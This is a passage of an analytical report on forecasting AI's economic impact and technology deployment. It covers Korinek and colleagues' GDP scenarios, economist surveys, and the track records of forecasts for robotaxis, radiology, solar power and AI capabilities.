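The paper assumes that diffusion follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%. Starting from 10% in mid-2026, this implies a speed of 0.23 in the modest scenario, 0.51 in the substantial one and 0.74 in the extreme one. Climbing from 10% to 90% would then take 19, 9 or 6 years. Even the modest scenario is faster than the median of 27.5 years that Greene and colleagues found for past technologies. At that median pace, diffusion would reach about 16% by 2030, compared with 20% in the modest scenario.

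On the same curves, diffusion would be about 14%, 19% or 25% at the end of 2027, depending on the scenario. A good survey at that point could distinguish between the scenarios, but it would have to ask what share of each task people do with AI. The Census Bureau's count of firms that use AI at all would not be enough.

Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults in August 2026 about capability, use, speed, automation and job searches. They ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 people who answered every question. The median result was GDP 8.6% higher than without AI, close to the substantial scenario, and the middle half of results ran from 3% to 19%. This range shows how much people disagree, not how likely each outcome is. About 30% of respondents expected AI to save no time, even on tasks that suit it.

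### Extreme scenarios are not upper bounds

AI could affect the economy more than the extreme scenario projects, because that scenario leaves out robots and assumes AI affects only half of the economy's tasks, although cognitive work makes up 62% of employment. If people used AI for every instance of cognitive work, with the same gain and automation share as in the extreme scenario, GDP would be about 135% higher instead of 43% in the version without job-search delays.

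GDP also depends on the supply of capital, which the model represents with a single number for how much investment responds to higher returns. When Korinek and colleagues varied this number, GDP in the extreme scenario ranged from 21% to 43% above its level without AI. Data centres and power plants are part of that capital, so a shortage of them could cut the gain by a third even if every firm wanted to use AI.

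A forecaster can get an upper bound from such a model by setting each input that raises deployment to the highest value it could take. The estimates from Binder's growth model come closer to that bound when factories run day and night and people reinvest everything. The three scenarios are more plausible than such a bound because Korinek and colleagues chose them to correspond broadly to published predictions. For the same reason, a forecaster can't use them to check whether the published range is too narrow.

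### Scenarios that change everything at once

All five inputs in the paper become more favourable to automation from one scenario to the next. Five inputs with three values each make 243 possible combinations, and the main results cover three of them. Some of the others lead to results outside the range of those three.

One example takes its capability, diffusion and productivity gains from the substantial scenario, and its automation, job-search difficulties and lack of new tasks from the extreme one. It also assumes that capital expands slowly. GDP is then 7.2% higher than it would be without AI, but workers' total income is lower by an amount equal to 4.3% of that no-AI GDP. Workers' total income rises slightly in all three main scenarios, so those scenarios alone don't show that workers as a group could lose income.

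Bundling also makes it hard to judge how likely a scenario is. Suppose high capability, high diffusion and high gains each have a 20% chance. The chance of all three is 0.8% if they are independent and 20% if they always occur together. Some connection is likely, because firms adopt reliable AI more readily. But a medical licensing law could limit diffusion however good the models are, so the connection is unlikely to be complete.

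The Forecasting Research Institute's scenarios have a similar problem, because each combines progress in software with progress in robots. A world with superb software and clumsy robots fits none of them well. Respondents had to choose the closest scenario, and those who departed from the descriptions mostly imagined faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robots. If some economists pictured working robots and others did not, part of their apparent disagreement about economics was really about AI. The Institute accepts that this is possible but thinks the effect was small, because the written explanations showed that respondents read the scenarios fairly consistently.

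The forecasts for 2050 have a further weakness, which is that the condition specifies what AI can do in 2030 but not how it develops over the next 20 years. One economist might assume that progress stops after 2030, and another that it continues until machines can do everything. Because both started from the same condition, the difference between their forecasts would count as disagreement about economics, even if it came from their assumptions about AI.

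### From 3.5% growth to yearly doubling

In the rapid scenario, AI and robots are better than people at most tasks, and the economy grows 3.5% a year, doubling in about 20 years. Binder calculates that a fully automated economy could double in one or two years. The two conditions sound similar, but Binder's growth rate is more than ten times as high.

Part of the gap comes from the difference between "most" and "all", because the few tasks that still need people can slow the rest. Another part comes from the instructions, since economists had to allow for laws, habits and slow organisations, whereas Binder assumes that people build and use the machines. A condition such as "as fast as technically feasible" removes these obstacles, so the forecast is an estimate of what supply allows.

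Slow adoption can't explain the whole gap, however, because in the rapid scenario economists expect generative AI to assist with 62% of working hours by 2050. Yet they expect GDP in 2050 to be only 25% larger than in their overall forecast, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario produces a larger gain by 2030, with people using AI in only 30% of all work. The comparison is rough, because the economists' overall forecast already includes some effect from AI. Still, the economists must believe either that AI does little in the hours it assists with, or that other problems offset much of the gain.

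Their written reasons also include trade wars, an ageing population, shortages of chips and power, and the possibility that rapid progress would lead to social unrest or war. Several point out that no developed country has sustained double-digit growth, but this is weak evidence here because no country has had machines that outperform people at most tasks.

Anchoring may also have lowered the forecasts. The survey displayed past growth rates prominently beside the questions, and the Institute concedes that this may have kept answers close to those rates. The Institute could test this by hiding the historical charts from a random half of respondents. Anchoring would not explain everything, since AI specialists saw the same charts and gave a higher figure.

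People can also accept a condition without thinking through what it means. Cunningham (2026), in *Taking AGI Literally*, writes that he worked on the economics of AI for two years before he really asked himself what would happen if computers could do everything people can. He now thinks the world would "go bananas". If an economist who studies AI can overlook this for two years, some survey respondents may have read the rapid scenario and imagined much smaller changes, such as better office software.

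The AI Futures Project gives a much higher conditional forecast. Its plan for slowing AI research still involves "economic growth roughly doubling every year". This could mean that the economy doubles each year, or that the growth rate does, which would take it from 2.5% to 40% in four years. Either would soon far exceed the 3.5% in the economists' scenario, even though that scenario assumes rapid AI progress. The AI Futures Project expects the world to make full use of the AI that its plan allows, while the economists expect people to use even excellent AI slowly and with limited results.

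A better survey would replace the single rapid scenario with several narrower ones. In one, economists could assume that machines can do every job in mining, manufacturing and construction, then estimate how many robots would be at work ten years later and how fast the economy would be growing. A low robot estimate would suggest that the economist expects supply, law or adoption to limit deployment. An economist who expected billions of robots but only 3.5% growth would disagree with Binder about economics.

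## How have earlier deployment forecasts turned out?

We won't know for years whether the economists or the AI Futures Project came closer. We can already check older forecasts, and some were badly wrong. Companies promised large robotaxi fleets years too early, and a leading AI researcher expected AI to displace radiologists, who are still in demand. The International Energy Agency (IEA) greatly underestimated how many solar panels the world would install.

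### Robotaxis

In March 2018 Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, said it would add up to 20,000 electric Jaguars to its fleet. Jaguar would build them in the first two years of production, by about 2022, and they could serve a million trips a day. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year, because a software update would turn customers' existing cars into driverless taxis.

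Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Its cars served 13 metropolitan areas by September (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*). Tesla is far behind Waymo. A crowdsourced tracking site recorded 54 driverless Teslas in Austin over two weeks in August 2026 (Engadget, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). Musk had said the whole fleet would run without safety drivers by the end of 2025.

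Capability explains most of Tesla's delay, since the company had plenty of cars but they could not drive themselves. Tesla has since told owners whose cars have the computer it presented in 2019 that this hardware cannot support unsupervised driving, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026). Tesla now hopes to allow unsupervised driving in customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027, and only inside its robotaxi zones.

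Waymo began offering driverless rides to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020, so the technology arrived roughly on time in one easy place. Making it work in harder cities took years longer.

Regulatory approval seems to have mattered less than capability. Arizona had few restrictions, yet Waymo's service there stayed small for years. In California, a safety monitor still rides in every Tesla robotaxi under the state's permit rules, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026). But the state lets Waymo operate without one, and Waymo gave 1.53 million driverless rides there in September 2026. Regulators stopped Waymo's rival Cruise in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, though that was partly a failure of capability too.

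Cost has probably become a more important cause of delay since self-driving cars began to work. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles in California without a passenger, and the company can't charge for those miles. It also has to pay for vehicles, depots and remote staff. Nobody can say exactly how much of the delay is due to cost and how much to safety, because a company decides when its cars are safe enough partly by what an accident would cost.

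Waymo now reportedly plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, the same number it once expected by about 2022. To meet that target, its fleet would have to double every six months. The plan also calls for 8,000 cars by the end of 2026, which looks doubtful because Engadget put the fleet at about 4,000 in August and Stumpf gave the same figure two months later.

Choosing a flattering measure also makes it easy to overstate progress. By December 2026 Tesla's zone in Austin covered 690 square miles, about 4.6 times the area Waymo served there, according to Teslarati's *Tesla expands Austin Robotaxi geofence to include major suburbs* (2026). In August Waymo had more than 300 cars in the city. Reuters' *Tesla rolls out unsupervised robotaxis in Austin* (2026) reported in June that customers of Tesla's much smaller fleet sometimes waited over half an hour for a ride. Tesla would have led in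 a forecast of area served but been far behind in a forecast of rides.

### Radiology

Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. The New Republic quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

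The ten years are now up, and radiologists earned an average of $571,000 in 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects their employment to grow 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations (CNN, *This job has become the ultimate case study*). An American College of Radiology study projects growth until 2055 (New Savanna, *Are radiologists here to stay?*, 2025).

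Employment is a poor measure of how much radiologists use AI, however. *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (The Star, 2025) reports that one tool at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, saves a radiologist 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image. A hospital can save time like this and still need more radiologists if demand for scans grows. Suppose that reading images is half of a radiologist's work, that AI cuts reading time by 30%, and that doctors order 25% more scans. The hospital then needs 0.85 × 1.25, or about 1.06, times as many radiologists. An ageing population seems to be increasing the demand for scans.

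In an email to The New York Times, quoted in an article reposted by Raj, Hinton later said that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about timing but not direction. The economist Joshua Gans heard the original talk and found the argument compelling. In *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016*, Gans recalls that the book he then co-wrote, *Prediction Machines*, listed five jobs that people would still have to do, including choosing which image to take and deciding when to overrule the machine. That forecast has held up better than Hinton's because it broke the occupation into tasks.

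One Chinese company, iKang, did reduce its number of radiologists. It runs more than 150 preventive medicine branches and interprets 7 to 8 million images a year. Gong, Li and Liu (2026) report in *AI Didn't Replace the Radiologist. It Replaced the Junior One* that iKang had AI read each image first and reorganised the rest of the work. Mayo's radiology staff, by contrast, grew 55% in a decade. This is probably partly because iKang's images are easier to read, since routine check-ups mostly involve healthy people. But iKang also divided the work differently, which suggests that Hinton misjudged how hospitals would organise the work as well as what AI could do.

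His advice could have done harm. Radiologists in the United States train for about nine years after college, so a student who decided against the field in 2016 would otherwise have qualified around 2025, during a shortage of radiologists. The physician who wrote the New Republic article knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

### Solar power

In 2009 the world had 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, and the IEA projected 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that figure in 2016, as The Economist pointed out in June 2024, and had 1,419 gigawatts by 2023. Even the campaign group Greenpeace had forecast only 921 gigawatts for 2030. The IEA's projection implied that capacity would double about every six years, but it doubled about every two.

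Later editions of the IEA's yearly outlook started from the higher totals but again showed annual installations levelling off, while actual installations kept climbing. Policy changes partly explain the errors, because the agency's main scenario was conditional on governments' existing or announced policies, and governments went on to adopt stronger ones. But it's hard to attribute repeated underestimates to policy alone.

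Modellers also badly underestimated how fast solar power would get cheaper. *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year, and none exceeded 6%. The cost actually fell by 15% a year, which adds up to about 80% over ten years, compared with 23% in the average projection.

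The modellers set V too low in the deployment formula, and their error carried over to the other terms. German subsidies created early demand for solar panels, Chinese manufacturers built factories to meet it, and the extra production lowered prices, which brought in more buyers. A physical ceiling calculated from the factories of 2009 would also have been too low within a few years. This is the main reason to doubt low forecasts for robots, which factories can also mass-produce, though this cycle of growing demand and falling prices can start only once robots do work that people will pay for.

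### Can forecasters do better with a formula?

J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond tested a simple method on 53 technologies in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016). They assumed that a technology's cost falls by the same average percentage each year, with random shocks that add up over time. They then pretended to stand at many past dates, forecast the costs that followed, and compared the errors with what the method predicted. In its simplest form, the variance of the error is

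σ² × (τ + τ²/m),

where the error is in the natural logarithm of cost, σ is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of years of past data. The τ comes from future shocks and the τ²/m from not knowing the true trend. If σ is 0.15 and the forecaster has ten years of data, a forecast for next year has a typical error of about 17%. For ten years ahead, the typical error is a factor of two in either direction.

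The method worked well across very different technologies, which makes it more useful than a single number stated with confidence. But it forecasts cost, not uptake. The technologies also had long price records, so the data probably include few technologies that failed.

Experience curves forecast cost from total production instead of time, assuming that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2018) tested them on 51 products and technologies in *How Well Do Experience Curves Predict Technological Progress?* and found that they work reasonably well, often about as well as a time trend. The two methods give much the same forecast when production grows steadily, but they would differ if robot production suddenly took off. Suppose each doubling cuts the cost of a robot by 20%. Raising total production from 100,000 robots to 10 million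 would then cut the cost by 77%, whether that took three years or twenty. A time trend fitted to the years before a sudden takeoff would miss most of that fall.

Forecasters who rely on judgement haven't clearly beaten simple rules such as extending the current trend. A 2022 tournament included 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record). Of its 172 questions, 38 have resolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, individuals did no better than an algorithm that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate than individuals' answers, but it still did not clearly beat the algorithm. The algorithms had an advantage because many questions were about things that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen.

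Forecasters in the same tournament were too optimistic about carbon capture and hydrogen, which suggests that solar power is a limited guide to other technologies. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Solar panel costs had already been falling for decades by 2009, whereas carbon capture from the air had hardly any commercial record to extrapolate from.

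### The record on current AI

Experts have generally underestimated what AI would be able to do. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Late in 2025, the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expected the best score on a hard programming test to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A commenter points out that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% means five, and earlier models had together solved three.

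People who follow AI closely have done better on capability but not on revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on a survey of 421 forecasters, mostly recruited through an AI newsletter and social media, who predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025 about a year ahead. The table shows some of the results.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
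|---|---|---|
| Score on very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Score on simple computer use (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Score on hacking contests (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

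The survey gave forecasters an outdated starting figure for revenue, $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. Applying the same growth to the correct figure would have produced a forecast of about $22 billion, still far too low. Ajeya Cotra, who came third, writes in Planned Obsolescence that she was likewise somewhat too optimistic about test scores and much too pessimistic about revenue.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the pace of real events with the *AI 2027* scenario for each quantity the scenario predicted. Overall, events in 2025 moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Software repair was one of the slowest areas. The scenario had scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

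*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the group's estimate to 70–90% in August 2026, with 75% as the central figure. This increase may overstate how far reality has caught up with the scenario, because the new grading leaves out some old predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores. The estimate also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Counting each prediction equally in the first grading would have given 75% instead of 65%, mostly because nearly half of the predictions were about computing power. The scenario's writers are also grading their own predictions, although they list their misses. The largest miss was about how much the public would care about AI, and the Chinese government takeover of AI development that the scenario described for mid-2026 has not happened either.

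The scenario's revenue forecast has again proved too low in 2026. It projected that the leading company would earn $55 billion a year, but Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was already equivalent to $68 billion a year. Revenue is only a rough measure of deployment, but this is the clearest test so far of a forecast of AI use. Forecasts for robots have mostly been revised, and few can yet be checked against outcomes.

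Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast had a similar mix of errors. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, AI beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2022, three years earlier than he had predicted, but the rise in AI propaganda he expected did not appear.

Forecasts of the inputs to AI also have an uneven record. A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective on the models by Cotra and Tom Davidson. The models' forecasts of company spending and of computing power per dollar were close. But the models assumed that software would become 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was 200%, according to the retrospective. Over five years, growth of 30% a year compounds to about a fourfold gain, and 200% a year to more than 200-fold. Estimates of how many AI workers a given stock of chips can run could be wrong in the same way.

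### How far three cases can be generalised

Robotaxi companies mostly misjudged capability, which made V smaller than they expected. Hinton misjudged V, uptake and the demand for scans. The IEA misjudged cost, and then how supply and policy would respond to it. None of these errors began with a physical shortage, but the ceiling can still matter. Carmakers could easily have built 20,000 more cars, but too few of them would have been able to drive themselves for the production limit to matter. Demand for AI chips, by contrast, is already strong enough to make memory scarce.

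Three famous cases can't show how often forecasts fail or in which direction, because people remember them for being wrong. The forecasters also had different incentives, since Waymo and Tesla were promoting their own products while the IEA was working out the effects of government policy. Larger collections of forecasts look more accurate. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions, in which crowds' probabilities generally matched how often events happened, though with systematic bias in some important areas. The forecasts were made from hours to years ahead, and most had nothing to do with how a new technology spreads.

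A good short-term record is also weak evidence that a forecaster will be right about the long term. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions was almost unrelated to their views on risks over the rest of the century. Forecasters who were right about AI revenue in 2025 may therefore be no better than others at forecasting robots in 2040.

Forecasters can improve deployment forecasts by checking whether the technology already does paid work without close supervision and whether there are several years of data on its cost and use. The cases do not justify simply adding ten years to every forecast or halving every delay. Solar power met both conditions in 2009, while robotaxis met neither in 2018. AI for programming now does some paid tasks without close supervision, but the data on its cost and use cover only a short period. Shipments of humanoid robots are growing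 rapidly, but the robots do little useful work, so for now a forecast for them is more like the robotaxi promises than the forecasts for solar power.
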